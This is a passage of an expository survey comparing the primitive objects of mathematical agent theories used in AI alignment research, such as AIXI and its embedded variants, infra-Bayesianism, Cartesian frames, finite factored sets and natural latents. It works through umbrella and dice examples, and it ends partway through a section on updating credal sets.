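# What mathematical theories of agents start from: histories, random variables, partitions and frames

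## What is a primitive object, and why does the choice matter?

Mathematical theories of agents precisely describe things that make choices, such as people, companies, robots and computer programs. Economists and philosophers built the older theories to work out what a rational choice is. More recently, some researchers have built theories for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. They hope that theorems about agents in general will also hold for AI systems not yet built.

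One mathematical theory of agents starts with a sequence of actions and observations, another with a table of choices, and another with a finite set and some ways of dividing it up. These are primitive objects, meaning that the theory takes them as given and does not define them from anything simpler. A derived notion is a concept that the theory defines from its primitive objects. Every theory needs some primitives because each definition uses other terms, and the chain of definitions has to stop somewhere.

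Geometry can start from different primitive objects. In David Hilbert's 1899 axioms, points and lines are primitive. Hilbert doesn't define them, but lists rules they obey, for instance that exactly one line runs through any two different points. Coordinate geometry starts from numbers instead. A point is a pair of numbers such as (3, 4), a line is the set of all pairs that satisfy an equation such as y = 2x + 1, and the distance from (0, 0) to (3, 4) can be calculated as 5. Both approaches lead to the same theorems about triangles, but coordinates also introduce an origin and two axes, which the theorems don't depend on.

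A theory cannot explain what its primitive objects consist of or why they exist, because it has no simpler terms for doing so. This does little harm in geometry, but Kosoy and Appel argue in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that it can matter a good deal in a theory of agents. Suppose a theory assumes that an agent exists and exchanges signals with a world. People count it in favour of the theory of evolution that it explains how they came to exist, and they then use evolution to predict, for example, that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. An agent that reasons by a theory that assumes its existence cannot count such an explanation in evolution's favour, because it takes its own existence as an axiom that needs no explanation.

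Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, makes a related complaint about variables. Judea Pearl's methods use statistics to infer which variables influence which others, and so which came earlier. These methods need a list of variables to start with, and Garrabrant points out that much of the result depends on that list. If the list is wrong, valid reasoning from it can still lead to a wrong conclusion, and a theory that takes the list as given offers no way to detect the mistake.

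### The umbrella situation and the basic concepts

We can compare all the theories using one small example. It either rains or doesn't, and someone either carries an umbrella or doesn't. This gives four possible worlds, each a complete way things could turn out, at a chosen level of detail. Carrying the umbrella is worth 0.8 whatever the weather, because it is a nuisance but keeps the person dry. Not carrying it is worth 1 if it doesn't rain and 0 if it does.

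The person looks outside before deciding in the seen-weather version and decides without looking in the unseen-weather version. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) has the same four worlds in both versions, but no payoffs. Adding payoffs lets us measure the difference between the versions. If the chance of rain is one in five, a person who cannot look gets 0.8 on average from either choice, while a person who looks first and carries the umbrella only in rain gets 0.96. If rain is more likely than that, carrying the umbrella is the better choice for a person who cannot look.

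The later theories use eight mathematical concepts, and the umbrella example illustrates most of them. A set is a collection of things without order or repeats, such as the four worlds. A function is a rule that gives exactly one output for each input. The payoffs form a function whose inputs are worlds and whose outputs are numbers.

A policy is also a function. It takes a history, which is the record of what the agent has done and received so far, and gives the agent's next action. In the unseen-weather version the person has received nothing before choosing, so there are only two policies, to carry or not to carry. In the seen-weather version there are four: always carry, never carry, carry only in rain, and carry only in sun, which is foolish but still a policy.

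A partition divides a set into non-empty parts that do not overlap and together cover it. Sorting the four worlds by weather gives two parts with two worlds in each. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant suggests reading a partition as a question, here "is it raining?". In Filan's example, the question "what is the x-coordinate?" divides the plane into vertical lines, "what is the y-coordinate?" divides it into horizontal ones, and the two answers together identify a single point.

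The umbrella worlds have coordinates in the same sense, and more than one pair of questions can supply them. "Is it raining?" and "is the person carrying an umbrella?" together pick out one world. So do "is it raining?" and "does the umbrella match the weather?", where a match means carrying it in rain or leaving it at home in sun. Given the weather, we can define matching in terms of carrying, or carrying in terms of matching. Most people find carrying the more natural starting point, but the set of four worlds alone gives no reason to prefer it.

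The other concepts concern uncertainty. A random variable is a function that assigns a value to each possible outcome. For instance, "wet" is 1 in the world with rain and no umbrella, and 0 in the other three. Despite the name, the function is fixed, and the uncertainty is about which world is the actual one. A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a nonnegative number, and the numbers add up to 1. For example, rain might have probability 0.25 and sun 0.75.

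A joint distribution gives a probability to each combination of values of several variables. For weather and umbrella, it might give 0.2 to rain with an umbrella, 0.05 to rain without one, 0.15 to sun with one and 0.6 to sun without one. The chance of rain is still 0.25. The joint distribution also shows that this person carries the umbrella on four rainy days out of five and on only one sunny day out of five. This can't be calculated from separate distributions for weather and umbrella.

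Two variables are independent if learning one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent, given a third variable, if this holds for anyone who already knows the third. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) illustrate this in *Natural Latents* with many rolls of a die of unknown bias. Suppose a bag holds two loaded dice, one that lands on six with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.1. Someone draws a die blindly and rolls it twice. Before the first roll, the chance that the second will be a six is 0.5. If the first roll is a six, that chance rises to 0.82, because the die is now probably the one that favours sixes. But for someone who knows which die was drawn, the first roll doesn't change the chance of a six on the second. In the usual phrase, the bias screens off one roll from the other.

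### Agents outside their world, and agents inside it

Theories of rational choice usually start with an agent, a separate environment, and fixed channels between them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that this starting point assumes away much of what needs explaining. It compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, he can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he never has to think about himself. The paper calls agents like him "dualistic", and its main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Emmy lives in the real world and is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she reasons about and tries to influence.

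Emmy has no fixed function from actions to results that she can maximize, because her choosing is itself an event in the world. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it, which would have to include a complete model of herself. And because she is made of the same stuff as everything else, her reasoning can change or break, or come to contain parts that work against her goals.

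Demski and Garrabrant use a simple example to show why choosing between actions can be difficult. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Suppose it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the ten. To compare its options, it must still work out what would happen if it took the five. The standard method divides the probability that it takes the five and a given outcome follows by the probability that it takes the five. Both probabilities are zero, so the result is undefined.

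An agent that relies on logical proof can take the five even though the ten is worth more. One example is an agent that searches for a proof that the five leads to more money than the ten. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. If this agent proved the claim "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0", it would take the five, and the claim would then be true. The first part would be true because the agent would get 5, and the second because, in logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the claim would make the claim true, and the agent can prove that it would. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, the claim itself is therefore provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

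Demski and Garrabrant explain why the right answer is obvious to anyone outside the problem. Whoever poses the problem can try different agents in it, but only because they have already divided the universe into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole in it, "which is most of the work". An embedded agent would have to make that division from the inside, and a theory that takes the division as primitive can't explain how the agent would do so.

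The size of the world causes a separate difficulty for proofs about learning, which often assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, note that this assumption works only when the agent is more expressive than its environment, and that it can fail when the environment contains other agents of similar power. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy is on a certain list. The strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on the list itself. If so, and both of them play well, at least one of them faces an opponent whose strategy they had ruled out.

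People who work on AIXI accept a good part of this criticism. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and compare it to a person playing a video game. But the criticism does not show that the theory needs a new primitive object. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, keep histories but have the agent predict its own actions as well as its observations, so it treats itself as part of the universe it is learning about. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes the older framework as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

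Assuming less can also make a theory less useful. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a series of models in 2012, and in the most extreme of them the agent is only some bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Garrabrant told Filan that he goes down a level only when the pieces he has do not fit together, rather than trying to get "down to the atoms". On that view, a primitive object is a fair choice as long as it causes no trouble in the problems at hand, so different people can stop at different levels.

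### The programs

Six programs cover the main choices. In the table, a credal set is the set of probability distributions that an agent treats as possible. A subagent is, roughly, an agent that acts through a larger one, as a sales department acts through a company.

| Program | Main authors | Primitive object | Notions it hopes to derive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Marcus Hutter | Histories of actions and percepts (what the agent receives at each step) | The best behaviour in an unknown environment |
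| Infra-Bayesianism | Vanessa Kosoy, Alexander Appel | Credal sets | Guarantees for learners whose hypotheses describe the environment only in part |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Vanessa Kosoy, Alexander Appel | Computations and physical states | Which computations the universe runs, and where in it the agent is |
| Cartesian frames | Scott Garrabrant | Options for an agent, options for an environment, and the world that results from each pair | Inputs, outputs, time and subagents |
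| Finite factored sets | Scott Garrabrant | A finite set, with partitions that serve as its coordinates | Time order, and a form of independence that needs no probabilities |
| Natural latents | John Wentworth, David Lorell | Random variables with a joint distribution | Concepts that translate from one agent's model to another's |

Some of the six programs are successors to others rather than rivals. Kosoy and Appel worked on two of them and Garrabrant on another two, and in both cases the newer program grew out of dissatisfaction with the older one's primitives. Kosoy and Appel list infra-Bayesianism alongside AIXI as a theory that divides the universe too sharply into agent and environment. Garrabrant told Filan that when he had finished Cartesian frames, the function at the centre of each frame seemed "itself derived", although he had treated it as basic. He looked for something more basic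 and arrived at factored sets, which *Factored space models* (2024) has since developed further as a way of modelling probability distributions.

The programs also leave out different things. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) starts from the assumption that an agent can choose freely from a set of actions. A frame for the umbrella situation would therefore record what the person could do, but not how likely they think rain is. Wentworth and Lorell start with two agents who make the same predictions from different internal models. Their theory can describe how two people's ideas of the weather might correspond, but it does not include the decision to carry an umbrella.

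## What does a theory assume when it starts from histories of actions and percepts?

AIXI is the oldest of the six programs. Marcus Hutter first described it in 2000, and researchers still publish new versions of it. The theory starts from a finite set of actions the agent can take in one turn and a finite set of percepts it can receive in one turn. A percept consists of an observation and a reward, which is a number, usually between 0 and 1. A history is a sequence that alternates between actions and percepts, starting with an action.

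In the umbrella situation, the action set has two members, "carry" and "leave". One possible percept is "rain, reward 0.8" and another is "sun, reward 1". A one-turn history might be "carry; rain, 0.8".

A policy and an environment together produce a history. The policy chooses each action, or assigns probabilities to the actions if it chooses at random. The environment assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. Wyeth and Hutter write ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) for the probability that environment ν produces the percepts e₁ to eₜ when the agent takes the actions a₁ to aₜ. The actions to the right of the double bar are inputs, and the environment does not assign probabilities to them.

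Once a policy π meets an environment ν, every history has a definite probability. The value of the policy is the total reward that the agent can expect over m turns:

V(π, ν) = Σₜ Σₕ rₜ · π(a₁…aₜ ‖ e₁…eₜ₋₁) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

The outer sum runs over the turns t from 1 to m, and the inner sum over every history h that is t turns long. Each term is the reward on a history's last turn times the probability of that history. This probability is the chance that the policy chooses those actions times the chance that the environment produces those percepts. If the interaction never ends, the total could be infinite, so Meulemans and colleagues discount later rewards. A reward k turns away counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is a fixed number below 1.

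Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3. In the unseen-weather version, the history is one turn long. Carrying the umbrella has a value of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.8, and leaving it has a value of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The seen-weather version needs two turns, because a history begins with an action. The person waits, receives "rain, 0" or "sun, 0", and then chooses. The best choice has a value of 0.8 after rain and 1 after sun, so the best policy has a value of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.94.

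The extra 0.14 is due entirely to whether the weather comes before or after the choice in the history. Garrabrant hopes to derive time order from factored sets, but a theory of histories cannot derive it, because every history already has its turns in order.

### Learning which environment is the true one

Now suppose the agent has just moved to a new town and doesn't know the chance of rain. It considers two environments, a dry one where each day has a 0.1 chance of rain and a wet one where each day has a 0.5 chance. It gives each environment a weight of 0.5. Their weighted average, called a mixture, gives rain a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3, so carrying the umbrella is still better, 0.8 to 0.7.

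After each percept, the agent multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave the percept, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. A sunny day multiplies the dry environment's weight by 0.9 and the wet one's by 0.5. After two sunny days, the dry environment has a weight of 0.76 and the chance of rain has fallen to 0.19. Leaving the umbrella at home is now worth 0.81, slightly more than carrying it.

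AIXI applies the same method to a vastly larger class. Hutter takes every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, by estimates that only ever rise and that get as close as one likes to the true value. This class includes every environment that a computer can simulate. Each environment gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. If one environment needs a program ten bits longer than another, it gets about a thousandth of the weight. Simple environments therefore start with an advantage, but every environment in the class has some weight. The universal mixture, ξ, is the weighted sum:

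ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2⁻ᴷ · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), summed over all environments ν in the class

AIXI is the policy with the highest value in this mixture. The calculation of its next action works backwards from the last turn, as in the seen-weather calculation. It takes the value of the best action after each possible percept, averages these values using the mixture's probabilities for the percepts, and repeats this until it reaches the present.

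Programs that get stuck cause a complication. A program might print "rain" with probability 0.45 and "sun" with probability 0.45, and otherwise run forever without printing anything. The probabilities of the next percept then add up to only 0.9. A semimeasure allows for such gaps: the probabilities of all the ways to continue a sequence add up to at most the probability of the sequence so far. For environments, the condition is

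ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) ≥ Σ ν(e₁…eₜ₊₁ ‖ a₁…aₜ₊₁), summed over the next percept eₜ₊₁

and an environment that satisfies it is a chronological semimeasure. Hutter cannot simply leave out the programs that get stuck, because no general method can pick them out. In the value formula, a history that stops earns nothing more, so AIXI in effect treats the missing probability as a chance of getting no reward from then on. Meulemans and colleagues give it to a special symbol, which means that the universe has ceased to exist and the agent with it. It can also stand for ignorance about what comes next, a reading that leads towards credal sets.

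AIXI predicts very well if the true environment is in its class. The mixture then gives that environment some weight, and a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins shows that the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if the environment keeps changing. The total loss from wrong predictions is at most proportional to K, so the agent learns simple environments quickly. But the theorem covers only the history that actually unfolds, and AIXI may never find out what its other actions would have led to.

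In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) calls AIXI in a sense the most intelligent agent possible, but notes that it is incomputable, so no computer can run it. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) presents it as a gold standard for practical programs to approximate. He also hoped it would prove to be a model of rational agency with no parameters to set.

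The programming language remains a parameter, because the length of a program depends on it. Jan Leike and Hutter show how much this choice matters in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). For AIXI with any universal mixture, they construct a second universal mixture that puts almost all its weight on one environment. That environment gives no reward after the first action this AIXI would take, and full reward after any other. Judged by the second mixture, this AIXI scores close to 0, while the best policies score close to 1. They also show that any computable policy, including "do nothing", is nearly optimal under some universal mixture. AIXI is therefore optimal only relative to the chosen language.

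### What Hutter fixes before proving anything

The theory also fixes the sets of actions and percepts, how the agent and environment take turns, the number of agents, and the boundary between agent and environment. It assumes that nothing outside the agent can interfere with its policy.

The choice of action and percept sets seems to matter least, and is largely like the choice of axes in geometry. Catt calls the choice of possible rewards a free variable of the theory. He proves that a Bayesian agent whose only rewards are 0 and 1 can learn just as well as one with any other set of rewards, though he also finds situations in which two rewards cannot carry the information needed. He also shows how to replace very different action sets, such as chess moves and steering, with a single small set without changing how the agent and environment interact.

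The assumption that the agent and environment take turns is stronger. The environment does not change while the agent chooses, however long the calculation takes, so the agent loses nothing by thinking longer. But a person who spends all morning working out whether to take an umbrella has also chosen how to spend the morning. A history cannot record that choice unless the action set includes "keep thinking".

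There is also only one agent, and everything else, including other people and other copies of the same program, belongs to the environment. This is a problem for AIXI because its class of environments does not include AIXI itself.

A theory that draws this boundary between agent and environment also assumes that nothing in the environment can change the agent's policy. Wyeth and Hutter point out that AIXI makes this assumption. If lightning strikes the person with the umbrella, a history can record that they go blind, because every later observation will be the same, or that they are paralysed, because their actions will no longer change anything. But it cannot record that the lightning has changed how they make decisions, because the policy is a function from histories to actions, and nothing in a history can replace that function with another.

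Catt's theorem about agents that come to harm has the same limitation. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its performance approaches the best possible in every environment of the class. Such an agent has to keep exploring, and Catt proves that it eventually becomes incapacitated ("essentially it will die"). Death here means that actions no longer make any difference. The agent is still optimal, because every policy is then equally good, and it still chooses an action on each turn.

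A theory that starts from histories doesn't have to give the agent a mixture of environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent, AIQI, which instead uses a mixture of rules for predicting future reward directly from the history and the next action. The theory still assumes histories, turns and a boundary between agent and environment.

### One distribution over whole histories

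Wyeth and Hutter try a more radical change with joint AIXI, an agent that assigns probabilities to complete histories and so predicts its own actions in the same way as its percepts. Its hypotheses are programs that output both actions and percepts. The theory still takes histories as primitive, but the agent now has to extract an environment from its beliefs before it can plan.

Wyeth and Hutter define two maps between the old objects and the new one. The map they call "dual" takes an environment and a policy and multiplies their probabilities, which gives a distribution over histories. The map "env" goes the other way. It keeps the probability of each percept given everything before it, and throws away the probabilities of the actions:

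env(ν)(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = ν(e₁ | a₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · … · ν(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ)

An environment therefore contains less information than a distribution over histories. Converting an environment into such a distribution requires adding the missing action probabilities, for instance by making all actions equally likely. Converting in the other direction can lose computability. A program may approximate the probability of every history from below, but a conditional probability is a ratio of two such probabilities, and raising the estimate of the denominator lowers the ratio.

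The order of the operations also matters. Suppose the agent in the new town has not yet seen any weather and considers two hypotheses about whole histories, each with weight 0.5. In one, the town is wet and the agent carries its umbrella with probability 0.9. In the other, the town is dry and the agent carries it with probability 0.1. If we turn each hypothesis into an environment and then mix them, the chance of rain is 0.3 whatever the agent does, and carrying the umbrella is better, 0.8 to 0.7.

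Joint AIXI mixes first and converts afterwards, so an action changes the weights just as a percept would. Leaving the umbrella at home raises the weight of the dry hypothesis to 0.9, because that hypothesis gave the action a probability of 0.9. The chance of rain drops to 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14, so leaving the umbrella has a value of 0.86. Carrying it has a value of 0.8, so joint AIXI leaves it at home.

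The agent has treated its own choice as evidence about the weather. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the world. In causal decision theory, an agent considers only what the action causes, and leaving an umbrella at home does not make a town dry. The choice is evidence in the same way as the first roll of the two loaded dice, which changed the odds of the second roll without affecting it. An example by Meulemans and colleagues has exactly the same arithmetic as the dice, with an action as the first roll and a percept as the second.

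Wyeth and Hutter think converting first is arguably the more natural definition. The resulting mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that joint AIXI's beliefs give it, and at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ordinary AIXI's mixture gives it, so it never predicts much worse than either. But they concentrate on joint AIXI, because many researchers had assumed that it fails and nobody had proved that it does.

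Wyeth and Hutter use a very simple test environment. It has two actions, 0 and 1, and no observations, and the reward on each turn equals the action just taken. Ordinary AIXI predicts this environment well. Its mixture gives the environment some positive weight, so it always gives the correct percepts at least that much probability, however long the history gets. For joint AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter prove that there is an infinite sequence of actions for which the probability of the correct percepts shrinks to zero. The proof uses a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about predicting sequences in which every second bit repeats the bit before it.

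This result is limited to actions that an adversary picks. No program can generate the harmful sequence, and joint AIXI might never produce it. Wyeth and Hutter allow for an adversary because the agent's real actions come from a calculation that none of its hypotheses can perform, which makes it hard to prove anything about those actions. They do not know whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments when it chooses its own actions.

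They also find that normalising is a partial remedy. This means dividing the probability of each possible next symbol, on each turn, by the sum of those probabilities, so that they add up to 1. If the correct percept has probability 0.6 and the wrong one has 0, the remaining 0.4 is missing, and normalising raises the correct one to 1. The normalised predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment in the class, even if an adversary picks the actions.

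The copying environment is deterministic, so both theorems apply to it. Together they show that joint AIXI keeps too much probability on the possibility that the history will stop, rather than coming to expect the wrong reward. Normalising removes this error. Wyeth and Hutter think normalising is unlikely to work as well in environments that involve chance, such as a town with a 0.3 chance of rain, though nobody has settled the question. They conclude that Hutter had good reason to build a separate mixture for environments.

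### Agents that can be among their own hypotheses

AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its class, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is outside the class, and the convergence theorem no longer applies. Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding more policies to the class does not solve this. If Alice adds Bob's actual policy to the policies she considers possible, her beliefs change, and so her best policy may change. Bob then has to add her new policy to the ones he considers possible, which may change his best policy, and so on. Alice and Bob need a class that already contains the best policies of agents who use that class.

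Reflective oracles provide one. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle, such as whether a program prints 1 with probability greater than p. A program could ask this about itself, with p set to one half, then print 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering yes or no at random, with equal chances. The program then prints 1 with probability exactly one half, in which case the oracle may give either answer.

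Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that such oracles exist. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein use them to define the class of environments that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. Reflective AIXI is the best policy for a universal mixture over this class, which includes environments that contain other reflective AIXIs. The oracle also removes missing probability by dividing it among the possible outputs when a program might get stuck. The division may be arbitrary, so programs that get stuck influence the mixture in a way unrelated to simplicity.

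Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answers, though it never indicates when it has reached them. Reflective AIXI can therefore be approximated by a program that keeps improving for as long as it runs, and nobody has shown this for AIXI without allowing a margin of error. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve itself. Reflective AIXI's environment can now contain other agents, but the agent still does not count itself as part of what it is learning about.

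Self-AIXI, which Catt, Hutter and others proposed in 2023, learns about itself. It has one mixture over environments and another over the policies it might be following. It chooses the action that would be best now if it then carried on as its model of itself predicts, rather than planning all the way ahead. Since that model learns from the agent's past choices, the agent can come to expect similar improvements in its future choices.

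For this to work, the policies that Self-AIXI considers must include the one it is following. Its inventors assumed this without giving a class of policies for which it holds. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor supplied one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), again using reflective oracles. But meeting this condition does not guarantee good decisions. Meulemans and colleagues construct a computable environment and a programming language for which Self-AIXI never learns to act like an agent that plans all the way ahead. Its model of itself initially assigns a probability close to 1 to its continuing to take a particular one of two actions, and looking a single step ahead does not correct this.

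Self-AIXI also updates its two mixtures separately, using its actions only to revise its beliefs about its policy and its percepts only to revise its beliefs about the environment. In the new town, if it left its umbrella at home, it would learn that it tends to do so but would conclude nothing about the climate from that action.

### Agent and environment in a single program

Meulemans and colleagues combine the two ideas. Like joint AIXI, their agent, embedded AIXI, has a single mixture over "universes", each of which generates complete histories, and both actions and percepts change the weights. But the programs behind embedded AIXI's universes can consult an oracle, so the class includes universes that contain the agent itself. When the true universe is in the class, the agent's predictions of both percepts and actions converge to the truth.

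The agent compares its options by conditioning on each of them, which raises the problem of the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills. The theory therefore requires the mixture to give every action a nonzero probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough. The agent can then be almost, but never completely, certain of what it will do.

Conditioning on actions makes the biggest difference when an agent faces a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that considers its opponent's move independent of its own will defect. Embedded AIXI can reason that a copy of it will make the same move it does.

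Meulemans and colleagues argue that nobody needs to build this reasoning in, because it follows from the preference for short programs. Suppose the shortest program for an agent's policy is 1,000 bits long. A universe with two unrelated agents of this complexity takes about 2,000 bits to describe, while one with two copies of the same agent takes only slightly more than 1,000, because the program can use the same code twice. The universe with two copies therefore starts with a far greater weight. They prove that some links of this kind exist whatever the programming language and can be arbitrarily strong.

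An agent that treats its own actions as evidence can also keep a false belief because it never tests it. Suppose it believes that it leaves its umbrella at home only in universes where storms are about to ruin everything. It will then always carry the umbrella and never see evidence that it is wrong. Ordinary AIXI can hold similar beliefs about what an action would cause, but this agent only has to believe that the action is a sign of something bad. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, there are beliefs that make the policy look best and that experience never contradicts, so accurate predictions do not guarantee good choices.

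Meulemans and colleagues offer embedded AIXI with either a reflective oracle or a "reflective universal inductor". The inductor answers questions about the mixture's own predictions, and it leaves missing probability out instead of dividing it up arbitrarily. Every agent that uses it must have the same initial weights. Each may also ask only a limited number of questions per action, which rules out planning all the way ahead, though the agent can plan further ahead as time goes on. With either oracle, the agents are incomputable and must all share the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues admit that this sharing builds in some of the agents' agreement from the start.

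The new theory is also closer to the old one than the word "universe" suggests. If embedded AIXI plans all the way ahead, it acts exactly like an ordinary agent that is certain of a single environment, whose percept probabilities are the ones that "env" extracts from the mixture of universes. The two agents choose between policies in the same way but differ in what they are uncertain about, which matters if they explore to reduce their uncertainty.

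This theory, too, still takes histories as given. A universe may contain many agents, but a history records only one agent's alternating actions and percepts, in a code that somebody fixed beforehand. Meulemans and colleagues explicitly leave out cases in which the agent or the world changes the agent's policy. A program that prints whole histories could describe lightning that changes how the agent makes decisions. But when the agent plans all the way ahead, on every future turn, even after the lightning strikes, it replaces the actions the program predicts with those of the policy it is considering.

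## What changes when beliefs are sets of probability distributions over histories?

AIXI's convergence theorem assumes that the true environment is among AIXI's hypotheses. With reflective oracles, this condition can hold even in a world full of equally powerful agents, but the agents must share an incomputable oracle. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Kosoy and Appel (2020) instead accept that the true environment may not be among the hypotheses the agent can hold, which learning theorists call nonrealizability. They look for an agent that still does well if the environment has some simple property the agent can exploit.

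A Bayesian agent in this situation can keep making bad predictions however much data it gets. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes an agent that watches a coin and assumes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. After h heads in n flips, this agent gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the estimate settles at one half, which is a reasonable approximation. But suppose the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. At the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that has just been coming up, and that side doesn't appear at all in the next run.

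Kosoy gave another example in a 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP. Every second bit in an endless sequence is 0, and the other bits may be impossible for any computer to predict. A single probability distribution has to assign probabilities to those other bits too, and so does an average of many distributions, because the average is itself a distribution. Kosoy wants an agent that can believe "every second bit is 0" and have no opinion about the rest.

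### Credal sets and the worst case

A credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions, can express such a belief. Convex means the set contains every weighted average of its members, and closed means it contains its limits, as an interval does when it includes its endpoints. For Kosoy's sequence, the set contains every distribution that assigns probability 1 to sequences with a 0 in every second place.

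Suppose the person in the unseen-weather version of the umbrella situation knows only that the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.25. Carrying the umbrella is worth 0.8 whatever the chance of rain. Leaving it is worth 0.9 if the chance is 0.1 and 0.75 if it is 0.25. A Bayesian has to assign weights to the possible chances of rain. If their weighted average is the midpoint, 0.175, leaving the umbrella is worth 0.825, so the Bayesian leaves it at home.

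An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't choose weights within the set. It gives each policy π the lowest expected value that any environment ν in the set C allows, and picks the policy for which this number is highest:

V(π, C) = min V(π, ν), over all environments ν in C

By this rule, leaving the umbrella is worth 0.75 and carrying it is worth 0.8, so the person carries it. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities "Knightian uncertainty", after Frank Knight.

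Gelb defends the rule with a case in which averaging loses money. Bob thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be the right answer to each of two questions. A powerful predictor, Omega, asks him one of them, pays him $1.10 if he is right and takes $1 if he is wrong. Bob expects to gain 5 cents a round, so he bets. But Omega foresees his answers and asks a question he will get wrong, unless he would get both right. That happens only a quarter of the time, so Bob loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Gelb argues that Bob can avoid this only by giving up the assumption that his answers don't affect the facts. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Any plan for answering then loses money on average in the worst case, so she refuses to bet.

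This agent need not be pessimistic about everything, because it can consider many hypotheses and give each an ordinary weight. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the introduction that Kosoy and Appel now recommend over their own, calls each hypothesis a law, which takes a policy and returns a credal set over histories. The agent takes the worst case within each law and averages across the laws. Suppose the person gives a weight of 0.5 to a law that puts the chance of rain between 0.1 and 0.25, and 0.5 to a law that puts it at 0.05 or less. Leaving the umbrella at home is now worth 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.85, so the person leaves it.

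The belief has changed, but histories, turns and the boundary between agent and environment are still primitive. Kosoy and Appel make one adjustment at the boundary by requiring the agent to use a source of randomness in the environment, which may be biased or visible to others, whereas an AIXI-style policy can choose at random as if the agent had a private source. They try to remove the boundary only in infra-Bayesian physicalism.

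### Why updating needs more than a credal set

Credal sets are enough for an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance, but not for one that revises its beliefs as it goes. Kosoy and Appel show this with an example in which a person sees how a fair coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward. In the copying environment, the reward is 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the reversing environment, the reward after heads is 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads", while the reward after tails is 0.5 whatever the person says. The person considers both environments possible without assigning them probabilities.

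Before the flip, the best policy is to always say "tails". It is worth 0.5 in the copying environment and 0.75 in the reversing one, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the side that came up is worth 1 in the copying environment but only 0.25 in the reversing one.

Now suppose the coin lands heads. If the person updates each environment separately and forgets about tails, either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the answers look equally good and the person no longer has a reason to follow the plan. To fix this, the person must remember what each environment would have contributed through tails, which is 0.5 for the copying environment and 0.25 for the reversing one. Once these amounts are included, saying "heads" has a worst case of 0.25 and saying "tails" has a worst case of 0.5, so the person keeps to the plan.

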